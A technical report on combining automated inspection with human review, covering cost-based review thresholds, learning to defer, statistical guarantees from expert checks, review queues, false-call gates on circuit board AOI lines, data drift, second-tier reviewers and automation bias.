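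Telling a language model the costs of errors and escalations is a weak substitute for setting the review threshold in ordinary software. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that an error would cost four times as much as an escalation. The share of cases in which it made the lower-cost choice rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%, or to 78.8% when the model also reasoned at length first. After training on worked calculations, it chose almost perfectly if the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made up estimates, and the share fell to about 84%. Software can easily multiply probabilities by costs, but it needs a reliable source for the probabilities.

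Underconfidence also occurs in factory inspection models. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a classifier for industrial surface defects that sends images to human review when its confidence is below 0.90. The developers did not tune this threshold. The classifier sent 237 of 270 test images (88%) to review, including the only two it misclassified. It had correctly classified all 223 images with confidence between 0.60 and 0.90, so a threshold of 0.60 would have sent only 14 images, including both misclassified ones.

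Adopting 0.60 for that reason would be a mistake, because the same 270 images would serve both to choose the threshold and to show that it works. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) reports this problem in its own results. Its system flagged all 20 defective fabric images, but its developers had used those images to pick the threshold. Even on new images, 20 out of 20 would be modest evidence, since a system that misses 14% of defects would still flag all 20 about one time in twenty.

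*Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) recommends resetting the threshold before deployment, using separate lots that represent real production. This takes longer when defects are rare. At a defect rate of 0.4%, a plant has to determine the true condition of about 5,000 boards, including those the system would have passed, to find 20 bad ones.

### Unfamiliar parts

A system can be well calibrated on familiar boards and still be badly wrong on a new one. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case. One is ambiguity, where the model can't reliably tell the classes apart in that region of the data. The other is novelty, where the case is too unlike the training data.

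More training images won't necessarily resolve ambiguity. If a camera cannot capture the joints under a chip, boards with good and bad joints there produce the same picture. A calibrated system should then report a middling probability, and the cost rule can determine whether to send the board for human review.

The model's probability may mean very little when the input is unlike its training data. Suppose a supplier changes the coating on its boards from green to black. A model trained to choose between "good joint" and "bad joint" has to split its confidence between those two answers, and it might put 99.9% on "good" for a surface it has never seen. The remaining 0.1% for "bad" is below the 0.4% cut-off, so the board passes and no one knows the probability is meaningless. Broken sensors and gradual changes in production can cause the same failure.

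Hendrickx and colleagues describe a filter, separate from the model, that checks whether an input resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the filter stops it before the model makes a prediction. A plant would hold a board stopped this way as an exception rather than put its probability into the cost formula. The filter doesn't account for where the model tends to err, so the plant still needs the cost rule for ambiguous boards that resemble the training data.

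Asking a language model the same question several times and counting how often its answers agree doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, using 20 answers per question. When all 20 answers to a medical exam question agreed, the model Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time, and a smaller model 68%.

### Learning to defer

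A threshold on the model's confidence does not account for which cases the person handles well. Learning to defer does, by training the router, the software that decides who handles a case, on the person's errors as well as the model's. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this work assumes one model and one person, and trains on past cases with a known correct answer and a record of the person's decision.

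For example, suppose the model is wrong on 30% of boards with glare and the inspector is wrong on 40%. A confidence threshold would send those boards to the inspector because the model's confidence is low. A trained router would leave them with the model. The plant could also reduce the glare with a better lamp. If the model is wrong on 10% of boards with scratched labels and the inspector is wrong on 1%, the router would send those boards to the inspector, even though the model's confidence is higher on them than on boards with glare.

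Training data for the router is hard to get in a factory. The plant needs to know both the inspector's decision and the board's actual condition, but it rarely takes scrapped boards apart to check. If the plant treats her decisions as the truth, the router will be trained as if she never makes mistakes.

A person's performance also varies. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models the reviewer's accuracy as depending on how many cases she has already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on her workload. Under such a rule, a board that would go to the inspector in the morning could stay with the software in the late afternoon.

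Knowing a reviewer's weaknesses helps, but it doesn't remove their effect on accuracy. In the environmental simulation, accounting for a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time cut the cost by about 22%, mostly by asking for her help more selectively. Overall accuracy was still 84.2%, well below the 92.7% that the software reached alone.

### A guarantee from a limited number of checks

Even a carefully chosen threshold may look good in a trial by luck. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, offer a way to limit that risk without assuming that the AI's scores are calibrated. In their setting, one model drafts an answer, another scores it, and the drafting model revises until the score passes a threshold or it runs out of attempts. The method then works as follows:

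1. The organisation lists the rules it would consider, each with a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts.
2. It runs the workflow on new pilot tasks. Whenever an answer passes, an expert judges whether it is correct.
3. For each rule, a statistical test asks how likely so few errors would be if the rule's true error rate were at the tolerated limit. A rule passes only if this would be very unlikely.
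4. Because testing many rules gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck, the method makes each test stricter.
5. The organisation adopts the passing rule that releases the most answers. If none passes, experts handle everything.

With an error limit of 5% and a confidence level of 90%, the method has at most a 10% chance of adopting a rule whose true error rate among released answers exceeds 5%. This guarantee holds for any number of expert checks, but with few checks the method may approve nothing.

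The guarantee assumes that pilot tasks are independent of each other and come from the same source as later tasks, that the models stay fixed, and that the expert's judgement is correct. A new supplier or a retrained inspection model would break these assumptions, and an inspector who misses 20% of defects would make the error rate look lower than it is. The guarantee limits the share of released items that are wrong, not the slip rate. If 1% of boards are defective, software that accepts every board has an error rate of 1%, which is within a 5% limit, but a slip rate of 100%.

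Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, using the 5% error limit. After 1,000 expert checks, it released an average of 2.5% of answers without review, because no rule passed in 27 of 30 repetitions. After 5,000 checks, it released 24.2%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. Simpler rules that waited for several high scores in a row either released over three quarters of the answers and broke the 5% limit, or released at most 1.3%. On a harder set of questions, 800 checks were not enough to approve any rule at 5%, although the best one had an error rate of 1.48% in the calibration data.

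The number of checks depends heavily on how far the true error rate lies below the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, a rule with a 5% error rate needed 600 checks to reach its automation target reliably, but a rule with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that the number must grow roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the limit, so no method of choosing which answers to check can avoid this growth.

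A plant with one fixed rule can do a simpler version of the calculation. To be 90% confident that fewer than 0.4% of the boards its system accepts are defective, the plant would have to examine 575 randomly chosen accepted boards and find no defects.

### Review capacity

The cost rule assumes that the inspector is free to review each board. Suppose the plant makes 10,000 boards in an eight-hour shift and sends 3% to review, and reviews average 90 seconds. The inspector has 300 boards to review, which takes 7.5 hours. That fits within the shift, but boards arrive unevenly and some take longer to review, so a queue forms whenever several difficult ones arrive together.

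The simplest queueing model assumes one reviewer, random arrivals and random review times. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the mean wait before a review starts is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average review time. At 3%, *u* is 0.9375, so the mean wait is 15 × 90 seconds, or 22.5 minutes.

| Share sent to review | Work per 8-hour shift | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 hours | 2.5 minutes |
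| 2.5% | 6.25 hours | About 5 minutes |
| 3% | 7.5 hours | About 22 minutes |
| 3.5% | 8.75 hours | The queue keeps growing |

At 3.5%, the inspector finishes 320 of 350 boards and leaves 30 for the next shift, which also gets more boards than it can finish. The waits are long-run averages, so a shift that starts with an empty queue will usually have shorter waits. But the model assumes the inspector takes no breaks, and a half-hour lunch would use up all the slack at 3%.

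A busy queue raises the cost of a review, because each extra board also delays the boards behind it. In this model, one more board adds about 9 minutes of total waiting when the plant sends 2% of boards to review, but about 6.4 hours at 3%. If an hour's delay to one board costs $1, a review at 3% costs about $8.40 instead of $2. With a perfect reviewer, this higher cost narrows the band from 0.4%–95% to about 1.7%–79%. Fewer boards then go to review, which shortens the queue and lowers the cost of each review, so the best band lies somewhere between the two.

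The inspector should keep getting the boards where review saves the most money. With these costs and a perfect reviewer, reviewing a board at 7.4% saves about $35, while reviewing one at 0.5% saves 50 cents. Ranking boards only by how close they are to 50% would focus the inspector's time on the wrong boards.

Saketos and colleagues work out the best rule for a queue of this kind, with language models answering questions and experts reviewing some of the answers. The confidence required to release an answer without review falls as the queue grows, so the system releases some answers that it would send to an expert if the queue were shorter. They assume that the experts are always right. The system also gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviewed it. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case early on, it stops sending those cases for review and the estimate is never corrected.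 To prevent this, they assume the worst plausible accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. A factory could also send the inspector a small random sample of accepted boards, but would have to count those reviews in her workload.

A threshold that moves with the queue is risky where an error could injure someone. When the queue is long, the software accepts more boards without human review, so a manager who cuts an inspector's hours in effect loosens the quality standard without signing off on the change. The plant can prevent this by letting the queue move the threshold only within limits that the quality department has approved. Once the threshold reaches a limit, the 30 boards that nobody had time to review stay on hold.

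## Human verification in circuit board inspection

Circuit board plants have a well-established version of this arrangement. A machine flags suspect solder joints, and a person checks them. The evidence in this section comes from electronics inspection except where noted.

### The machine and the operators

In surface-mount production, a printer applies solder paste to a bare board, a second machine places the components on the paste, and an oven melts the solder. An automated optical inspection (AOI) machine then photographs the joints. It takes measurements from the images, such as how far a component has shifted or rotated, and compares them with limits that a test engineer has set. If every measurement is within its limits, the board goes straight to the next production step. Otherwise it goes to a manual inspection station, where an operator labels each flagged joint as a true defect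 or a false call.

Engineers set these limits strictly because a missed defect costs far more than a false call, so there can be many false calls. *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield*, Siemens' undated case study of its factory in Rastatt, Germany, reports that the machines flagged 40% of boards and that 97.5% of those flags were false calls. For every 1,000 boards, operators had to check 400 to find 10 defective ones. The factory's head of process and technology says this leads to "alarm fatigue", which makes operators more likely to approve a faulty board.

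Some plants add a second operator to check the first. Rao, Heidary and Williams (2023), in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning*, analysed nine days of data that the manufacturer Bitron had published on 15,387 identical boards. The first operator judged about 4% of the items the machine flagged to be bad. A second operator examined those under a microscope and found no defect in about 20% of them.

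### What the operators never see

An operator reviews only the joints that the machine rejects, and a second operator reviews only those that the first also judges to be bad. A joint that passes any of these checks gets no further review.

Each check can therefore correct false calls from the one before, but it cannot recover defects that the earlier check passed. Suppose a board line produces 100 defective joints. The machine passes 5 of them, and the first operator wrongly clears 10 of the other 95. The second operator sees only the remaining 85 and cannot recover the 15 already missed. Adding a third operator might save some good boards from scrap, but it would not recover any missed defects and might add more.

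Operators may also see only a very small area of the board. *Defect Detection in Printed Circuit Boards Using Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes a system for bare boards that photographs an area about 28 mm across and saves a cropped image of each suspected defect, about 1.4 mm square, for operators to review. Operators therefore see a defect elsewhere in the photograph only if the system has flagged it too.

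Human inspectors also miss defects. *DVQI* (2023), a paper on another inspection system, cites a Sandia National Laboratories study in which inspectors missed 20% to 30% of defects across several types of inspection. Software trained on operators' labels learns to repeat their mistakes.

### A model between the machine and the operator

A machine-learning model, or gate, placed between the AOI machine and the manual station can reduce the operator's workload. The gate re-evaluates each flagged joint, clears those it classifies as false calls, and sends only the rest to the operator.

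Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, tested such gates on records from Siemens, where both work. The records cover 132 days on one production line in Bavaria and contain 440,274 flagged joints (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024, *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production*). Operators labelled 4,622 of these joints as true defects, so about 99% of the flags were false calls. The data leave out joints that the AOI machine passed, so the study can measure defects missed by the gate but not those missed by the machine.

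Pfab and Rothering divided the records into an earlier and a later half. They trained their models on a random 80% of the earlier half and tested them on the remaining 20%, which is common practice. They then cut the later half into five consecutive slices, each as large as the test set, to see what would have happened if a plant had installed the gate and kept using it. They repeated everything with ten random seeds, which determine the random choices in data splitting and model training, because a single run can look good by luck.

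They judged the gates by two measures:

- Volume reduction is the share of false calls that the gate clears, which saves the operator from checking them.
- The slip rate is the share of true defects reaching the gate that it clears.

A successful gate had to reduce volume by at least 40% with a slip rate of at most 1%. Pfab and Rothering had no earlier benchmark, but they describe these as realistic requirements for a factory. The slip limit is much stricter because a gate that clears too few false calls only leaves operators with the work they already had.

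### Why accuracy misleads

Because 99% of flagged joints are good, a gate that clears all of them is right 99% of the time but misses every defect. Pfab and Rothering included a dummy model that did this. The table compares its test set results with those of three of their trained models, averaged over the ten runs. XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees, and the balanced random forest compensates for the rarity of defects during training.

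| Gate | Accuracy | Volume reduction | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy that clears everything | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| XGBoost, tuned with standard measures | 99.3% | 99.3% | 7.8% |
| Random forest, tuned for the targets | 89.8% | 89.7% | 1.0% |
| Balanced random forest, tuned for the targets | 79.9% | 79.7% | 0.8% |

The two gates that met the targets were the least accurate of the four. The balanced random forest unnecessarily sent about a fifth of the false calls to the operator, and each counts as an error. The dummy made far fewer errors, but all of them were misclassified defective joints.

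The F1 score, which combines the share of defects a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, is a common alternative when one class is rare. The wrong gate also had the higher F1 score, with XGBoost at 0.70 and the balanced random forest at 0.07. The balanced forest scored low because most of the joints it sent to the operator were good. So many false alarms would be a serious fault in an alarm system, but here the operator would have checked those joints anyway.

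Even the two successful gates met the targets only on average. Pfab and Rothering also calculated a score that equals the volume reduction if a run stays within the slip limit and is slightly negative if it does not. The averages of this score imply that about five of the ten balanced random forests and seven of the ten ordinary ones stayed within the limit. A plant that trained either model once would have had a substantial chance of getting one that exceeded it.

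### Performance on later boards

Both gates failed as soon as they met data from the later half.

| Data | Balanced forest: slip rate | Balanced forest: volume reduction | Random forest: slip rate | Random forest: volume reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.8% | 79.7% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| Slice 1 | 7.3% | 67.5% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Slice 2 | 5.3% | 48.7% | 14.6% | 52.4% |
| Slice 3 | 8.6% | 65.3% | 15.0% | 65.4% |
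| Slice 4 | 9.4% | 78.0% | 10.9% | 76.0% |
| Slice 5 | 9.3% | 41.5% | 11.0% | 39.7% |

The later half contained roughly 2,900 true defects, judging by the totals and the defect rate in the test set. The gate would have cleared about 29 of them at a slip rate of 1%, but roughly 150 to 270 at the balanced forest's actual rates.

Volume reduction held up much better and fell below 40% only once, by less than one percentage point. A manager who looked only at the operators' workload would have thought the gate was working well.

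The main cause was drift in the data. When Pfab and Rothering plotted the measurements, they found clusters that appeared only during certain periods. The random split put joints from the same weeks into both the training and test sets. It probably also separated joints from the same board, since one board can have several flags. The test therefore measured how well the models handled conditions they had already seen. This also explains why the slip rate jumped in the first slice and then stayed fairly level, whereas a model slowly going out of date would have kept getting worse.

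Pfab and colleagues say that electronics production is sensitive to small external factors that can change unnoticed, and that someone may have modified the AOI program during the recording. The operators also changed. A single operator assigned each label, with an unknown error rate that may have varied.

The slip rates measure disagreement with the operators, and no one re-examined the joints to check who was right. Some of the apparent slips may therefore be good joints that an operator wrongly called bad, like those that Bitron's second operator cleared. A constant rate of such mistakes can't explain the results, because the same models agreed with the operators on about 99% of labelled defects in the test set, but a change in how strictly operators judged joints could explain part of the jump.

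### Setting the gate's threshold

The other problem was choosing the confidence threshold for clearing a joint. Pfab and Rothering divided the training data into five parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other four and found the threshold that cleared the most false calls within the slip limit. They then used the average of the five thresholds.

The threshold was unstable, probably because defects were so rare. Each part of the data contained fewer than 300 defects, so a 1% limit allowed only two to be missed. The threshold therefore depended on the two or three defects that looked most like good joints, and a different random split would put different ones in each part.

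XGBoost could have cleared 92% of false calls within the slip limit if the best threshold for the test set had been known beforehand. The more relevant result comes from fixing the threshold in advance, as a plant would have to do. Its slip rate then averaged 1.5%, and its volume reduction averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

Pfab and Rothering criticise earlier research for blurring this distinction. Thielen and colleagues (2020) adjusted their thresholds until there were no slips, apparently on the same data they used to report the result. Pfab and Rothering also recommend checking for changes over time before splitting the data, or at least using the most recent records as the test set. In their own case, that would have revealed the failure before any plant installed the gate.

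### Losing the labels

Pfab and Rothering point out that a plant needs labels to monitor the slip rate, but the gate's purpose is to stop people producing them. Once the gate clears a joint, no operator looks at it, so nobody records whether it was defective. This makes it difficult for the plant to detect drift from a rising slip rate and retrain the gate in response.

The remaining labels give little warning of a rise in the slip rate. Suppose 10,000 flagged joints include 100 true defects. At a slip rate of 1%, 99 of these reach the operator, and at 8%, 92 do. The number of defects on a line can easily vary by ten from one period to the next, so a drop of seven would look like chance, or even a small improvement in soldering.

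Retraining on those labels could make the problem worse, because they would include many examples of good joints that the gate flagged and almost none of defective joints that it cleared. Siemens says on its product page that manual inspection findings help its model "maintain accuracy over time". The findings can only do that if they include some joints that the gate would have cleared.

Later electrical tests and customer returns provide some of the missing labels, but they arrive late and cover only defects that cause a noticeable fault. Pfab and Rothering suggest random sampling as a simple remedy. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a similar practice in screening particle-detector sensors, where the inspector also sees 10% of the images that the software considers normal.

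### Results from other factories

The Rastatt case study describes a gate in live production on four lines. Siemens says the gate raised the share of boards that pass inspection the first time by 42%. The increase must be relative, since adding 42 percentage points to the original 60% would exceed 100%. The new share would then be about 85%, so operators would check about 150 of every 1,000 boards instead of 400.

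That is a large saving, but the case study gives no slip rate. A gate that cleared every flagged board would have raised the same figure to 100%. Siemens says it addresses concerns about slips when it assesses a model, and that the AI is consistently more accurate than the operator. Since 97.5% of flags were false calls, accuracy is again a weak test. The model also learned from the operators' labels, so showing that it outperforms them would require an independent judgement of the boards. Siemens sells the software, which is another reason for caution.

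Bosch has a newer system in series production, although it inspects fuel injector needles rather than circuit boards. In *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion*, Krishnaraj and Chopade (2026) left the image models unchanged and added ten fixed rules based on the plant's existing quality standards. For example, the rules ignore very small marks, allow larger ones away from the critical sealing line, and reject a needle if one image shows too many tolerable marks. On a separate set of 380 needles, the rules cut the share of good needles rejected from 57.6% to 10.9%, and the system still caught all 104 defective needles.

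This approach has an advantage over a learned gate, because an engineer can read each rule and compare it with the specification. But with only 104 defective needles, the test can't rule out a slip rate of nearly 3%. Also, 27% of the 380 needles in the evaluation set were defective, so the result doesn't show how the system performs over months of ordinary production. Krishnaraj and Chopade say that continued performance depends on stable optical conditions and on adapting the system to new kinds of defect.

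A plant can also adjust the AOI machine's own limits, which leaves no gate to maintain. *Design and Development of a Robust Tolerance Optimisation Framework* (Kogileru, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof of concept that reduced false calls by 18% without missing a known defect. That is less than half of the 40% Pfab and Rothering required. The result also covers only known defects, and, as described earlier, a plant that examines only flagged joints knows only about the defects its old limits flagged.

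Earlier studies of false calls are hard to compare with the Siemens study. In one reviewed by Pfab and Rothering, Jaidan and colleagues detected 97% of defects in their main test, a slip rate of 3%, but reported only accuracy (98.3%) for a further 2,000 samples. None of the four false-call studies in the review published its data or code.

### How far the Siemens result applies

The slip rates of 5% to 15% come from one line, one period and a handful of models. The models used the AOI machine's measurements, so a gate that used the images might do better or worse. Pfab and Rothering didn't test neural networks or retrain a gate during the later half. A plant that kept collecting labels and updated its model every few weeks might have avoided much of the decline.

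Other researchers can repeat the analysis, but they can't easily find out why the gates failed, because Siemens removed the names of the measurements and rescaled their values to protect company information. The licence in *Publication data* (Pfab, 2024) permits only non-commercial testing in connection with the paper that describes the data.

The test's weaknesses also apply to other plants. Accuracy is uninformative when few of the flagged joints are true defects, and a random split of the records can overstate the gate's performance if boards, suppliers or machine settings change. A plant can check its own gate by training it on older records and testing it on the latest weeks, provided operators are still labelling every flagged joint.

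## What a second reviewer catches and misses

Operators who check only the joints a machine has flagged cannot catch a defect in one it has passed. A second-tier reviewer can, if she also examines items the first tier has cleared, for example before signing off on a batch for release. A defect then gets through only if both tiers miss it.

### How often both tiers miss the same defect

Suppose the first tier misses 5% of defects and the second misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the second tier misses a fifth of the 5% that reach it, so 1% of all defects get through. Instrumental, which sells automated inspection, uses the same calculation to claim that two inspectors who each catch 80% of defects will together catch 96%. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* warns that such calculations are often wrong because they hold only if the inspections are independent.

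A more general formula allows for errors that tend to coincide. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, the share of defects that both tiers miss is:

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If the two tiers' errors are independent, the share of defects that both miss is the product of their miss rates, *a* and *b*. If the errors are correlated, the extra share is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two tiers' results, which are √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)) when each miss counts as 1 and each catch as 0. With miss rates of 5% and 20%, independent errors would let 1% of defects through. The product of the standard deviations is about 0.087, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 2.6 percentage points, for a total of about 3.6%.

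| Correlation | Defects both tiers miss | Share of first-tier slips that the second tier catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 28% |
| 0.46 | 5.0% | 0% |

The table stops at a correlation of 0.46 because the two tiers cannot both miss more than the 5% of defects that the first tier misses. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the second tier catches only about a quarter of the defects that the first tier misses. A test on randomly chosen defective boards would not reveal the problem, because the second reviewer would miss 20% of them whatever the correlation.

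### Why errors coincide

Errors can correlate even if neither tier knows what the other decided. Suppose 10 in 100 defects are hard to see. The machine misses half of those and none of the others, for a miss rate of 5%. The inspector misses 74% of the hard defects and 14% of the rest, or 20% overall. She therefore misses, on average, 3.7 of the 5 defects that the machine let through, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.31.

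A reviewer who relies on the machine's own photograph will miss any defect it doesn't show, such as a crack hidden by glare. A microscope, an X-ray or a lamp at another angle gives her a chance to find defects the machine could not, which is one advantage Bitron's second operator had.

An ambiguous specification also produces shared errors. If the standard says "no excessive solder" and everyone at the plant has learned to accept a certain bulge, a second inspector will accept it too. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014) looked at exception releases that involved inspection in the US nuclear weapons industry. The underlying problems included equipment calibration, unclear procedures and reliance on old guidance. A second inspector with the same gauge and instructions would have all of these problems too.

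The third cause is that the reviewer sees the AI system's verdict, and this is the cause a plant can control most directly. Its effect depends partly on how well people inspect without the verdict.

### The 20% to 30% figure

Vendors often credit Sandia National Laboratories, as *DVQI* does, with finding that human inspectors miss 20% to 30% of defects. Instrumental cites Sandia's 2012 work for the claim that manual inspection catches at most 80% of defects.

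Sandia National Laboratories' *Visual inspection* (2012) is a literature review that summarises other people's measurements. According to See's slides, it covered research since the 1950s and found that error rates of 20% to 30% were common. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues trace that range to a 1975 work by Drury and Fox.

The range covers both misses and false calls in complex inspection tasks, although misses are more frequent. See and colleagues put the minimum error rate for very simple accept-or-reject tasks at about 1 in 1,000. They also report detection rates of only around 50% in studies of liquid penetrant testing, which reveals surface cracks. A plant therefore can't assume that its inspectors miss 20% of defects, or that people can't detect more than 80%.

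Sandia later ran its own experiment, which See describes in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*. In it, 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones, a scrap rate See considers unusually high for visual inspection. Accuracy also varied widely by type of defect, from about 10% to 90% in early results shown in the slides.

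The experiment also tested second inspection. Inspectors rated their confidence in each decision, and other inspectors re-examined parts with low or medium ratings. According to the early slides, this might improve accuracy, but in the final results it was neither effective nor efficient. A likely reason is that parts that puzzle one inspector often puzzle the next, and nobody re-examines a part when the first inspector confidently overlooks a defect. A plant that sends a person only its AI system's low-confidence cases risks the same problems.

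In pharmaceutical manufacturing, PharmTech (2010) reports that second and third inspections of every item in a lot continue to turn up defects, and that an inspector who finds 85% of the defects in a standard test set has done very well. The quality unit commonly follows up with a random sample of 200 to 500 items, which can reveal a badly failed inspection but will often miss a few remaining defects. If 0.1% of a large lot is still defective, a sample of 500 has only about a 39% chance of containing a defective item.

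### Combining two verdicts

A second opinion can make inspection stricter or more lenient, depending on what happens when the reviewers disagree. The table shows the results of two rules for handling disagreements, based on the average rates in See's experiment and assuming the reviewers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Defective parts caught | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector decides | 85% | 35% |
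| Either inspector can reject | 98% | 58% |
| Both must reject | 72% | 12% |

Two inspectors catch fewer defects than one if both must reject a part for it to fail. Circuit board plants use this rule when a second operator sees only the joints that the first called bad.

The contrast shrinks if inspectors adjust how strict they are. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), a modelling study, first chose the best weights for each inspector's correct and incorrect decisions, then compared ways of combining the verdicts. Two inspectors did better than one, but the choice of combination method changed the system's performance by only 5% to 10%.

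Signal detection theory helps explain this. In the theory, an inspector forms an impression of how bad each part looks. Defective parts look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, so she has to choose how bad a part must look before she rejects it. If these impressions follow bell curves and See's inspectors keep the same ability to tell good parts from bad, each of two inspectors could demand stronger evidence before rejecting a part under the "either" rule, or accept weaker evidence under the "both" rule, so that the pair still rejected 35% of good parts. They would then catch about 92% of defects under the "either" rule and 90% under the "both" rule.

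In a factory, though, inspectors might not be told which rule applies. A reviewer who believes her rejection alone stops a board will choose a different cut-off from one who believes a colleague must confirm it.

### Rare defects

Inspectors tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. If 1% of 10,000 parts are defective, an inspector performing at the rates in See's experiment rejects 85 defective parts and 3,465 good ones, so fewer than 3% of her rejections are correct. She will probably learn to demand stronger evidence before rejecting a part, especially if each rejection brings a complaint from production.

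That change lets more defects through. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, an inspector who cut her false calls from 35% to 5% would catch only about 41% of defects, even though her eyesight and knowledge had not changed. The 41% figure is a calculation from the experiment's averages, and real inspectors may adjust less. Still, it shows why a result from a test set with many defects may not carry over to a production line.

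Boredom adds to the problem. In his part of the paper by See and colleagues, Drury argues that human detection becomes ineffective when only one item in a million is defective. He recommends looking instead for conditions that precede defects. For example, if a coating's average thickness has drifted towards its limit, defects will become more common even if nobody has found one yet.

A good first tier leaves fewer defects for the second to find. If 1% of boards are defective and the AI system misses 5% of those, about one in 2,000 of the boards it passes is defective. An inspector who checks 240 passed boards a shift would see a defective one about once every eight shifts. She will find it hard to stay vigilant when she may work carefully for more than a week without finding a defect, unless the factory adds boards with known defects to those she checks.

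### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. An inspector may approve a bad recommendation or miss a defect because the machine did not mark it.

Manufacturing Today argues, without giving measurements, that employees who have approved hundreds of accurate recommendations may stop examining them closely, which makes their role "ceremonial". See and colleagues similarly argue that once a machine takes over the search for defects in industrial inspection, the inspector's active task may become passive supervision, and lapses of attention may become more pronounced.

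A simple model shows how many more defects could get through when the inspector copies the machine's verdict. Suppose she copies it half the time and misses 20% of defects when she judges for herself. When the machine has missed a defect, she copies the mistake in half the cases and misses 20% of the rest, so she lets through 60% of the defects the machine missed. If the machine misses 5% of all defects, 3% get past both tiers, compared with 1% if she always judged for herself.

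Copying the machine lowers her overall miss rate from 20% to 12.5%, because the machine is right about 95% of defective boards. In that sense the AI system has made her a better inspector, but she now catches only 40% of the machine's misses, down from 80%. A manager who compared only her overall miss rates would not see this decline. Her errors and the machine's now have a correlation of about 0.33.

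Showing the reviewer the AI's verdict still helps. Inspection consists mainly of searching for possible defects and deciding whether they matter, and people are least reliable at searching. A box around a suspect joint helps with the search but may also draw attention away from the rest of the board.

*DVQI* describes a system that works this way. It draws red boxes around defects on circuit boards, shows each suspect component next to a good one, and learns from operators' reports of whether it was right. In a month of use at a manufacturer, its false-call rate was 0.11%, compared with 1.7% in internal testing, and its developers credit the operators' feedback. The paper reports a slip rate, which measures missed defects, of 3.7% in internal testing but doesn't report one for the month in the factory. If operators had copied the machine's mistakes, their feedback would have confirmed those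 mistakes as correct, and the damage would have appeared in the slip rate.

### When another check follows

People may also take less care when they know someone will check their work. See and colleagues list multiple inspections among the factors that affect inspectors' performance, but they don't estimate the effect.

Even a moderate loss of care can cancel the benefit of a second inspector. Two inspectors who each miss 20% of defects would jointly miss 4% if their errors were independent. If each became less careful and missed 45%, they would jointly miss about 20%, which is no better than one careful inspector. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would reach that same joint rate when each missed about 36%.

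People who configure inspection software may be less careful when they know a person will check its output. An engineer who wants fewer false calls may accept a less sensitive camera setting because "the inspector will catch the rest", while the inspector assumes that the camera has already caught nearly everything. A plant can discourage this by setting a separate limit on missed defects for each tier. It should also record each person's verdict under their own name, so that managers can see who missed which defects.

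### Four ways to arrange the review

A plant can arrange a second review in at least four ways, which differ mainly in what the reviewer knows before she decides.

| Design | What it does well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the AI verdict first | Speeds up the search and makes false calls easy to correct | Mistakes that look plausible, and defects outside the marked area |
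| The reviewer judges blind, then compares | Keeps the AI verdict from influencing her first judgement | Defects that the image or the specification hides from both |
| A third person reviews only disagreements | Concentrates expert time on contested items | Every defect that both earlier judgements missed |
| A reviewer countersigns a finished record | Finds missing entries, contradictions and unauthorised decisions | Physical defects that nobody recorded |

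Showing the reviewer the AI system's verdict first makes sense when the system has failed an item and the plant mainly wants to avoid scrapping good ones, because the reviewer is then supposed to challenge the verdict. It makes less sense for releases, where agreeing with the system sends the item to a customer.

Blind judgement takes longer because the reviewer has to do her own search. The software should lock her first verdict before it reveals the machine's. She may then change her verdict, but the software will record the change so that the plant can see whether she nearly always switches to match the machine. Hiding the machine's verdict removes only one source of correlation between the two verdicts, so she should also have evidence of her own.

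Having another person settle disagreements between the AI system and a reviewer can let through more defects than the AI system would alone. If the AI system misses 5% of defects and the reviewer independently misses 20%, both miss 1% and they disagree on another 23%. If the other person misses 20% of those, another 4.6% get through, for a total of 5.6%. This arrangement reduces false calls, which may make it worthwhile, but for a dangerous defect it would be safer to let a single rejection stop the item.

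How often reviewers disagree also depends on how they were trained. Quality Magazine describes a comparison of industrial radiography interpreters who read 96 selected X-ray images. Those who had trained together disagreed in 17% of cases, while those who had learned from individual masters disagreed in 44%. Common training could therefore greatly reduce a third reviewer's workload. But it could also teach everyone the same mistake, so that reviewers agree and still miss the defect.

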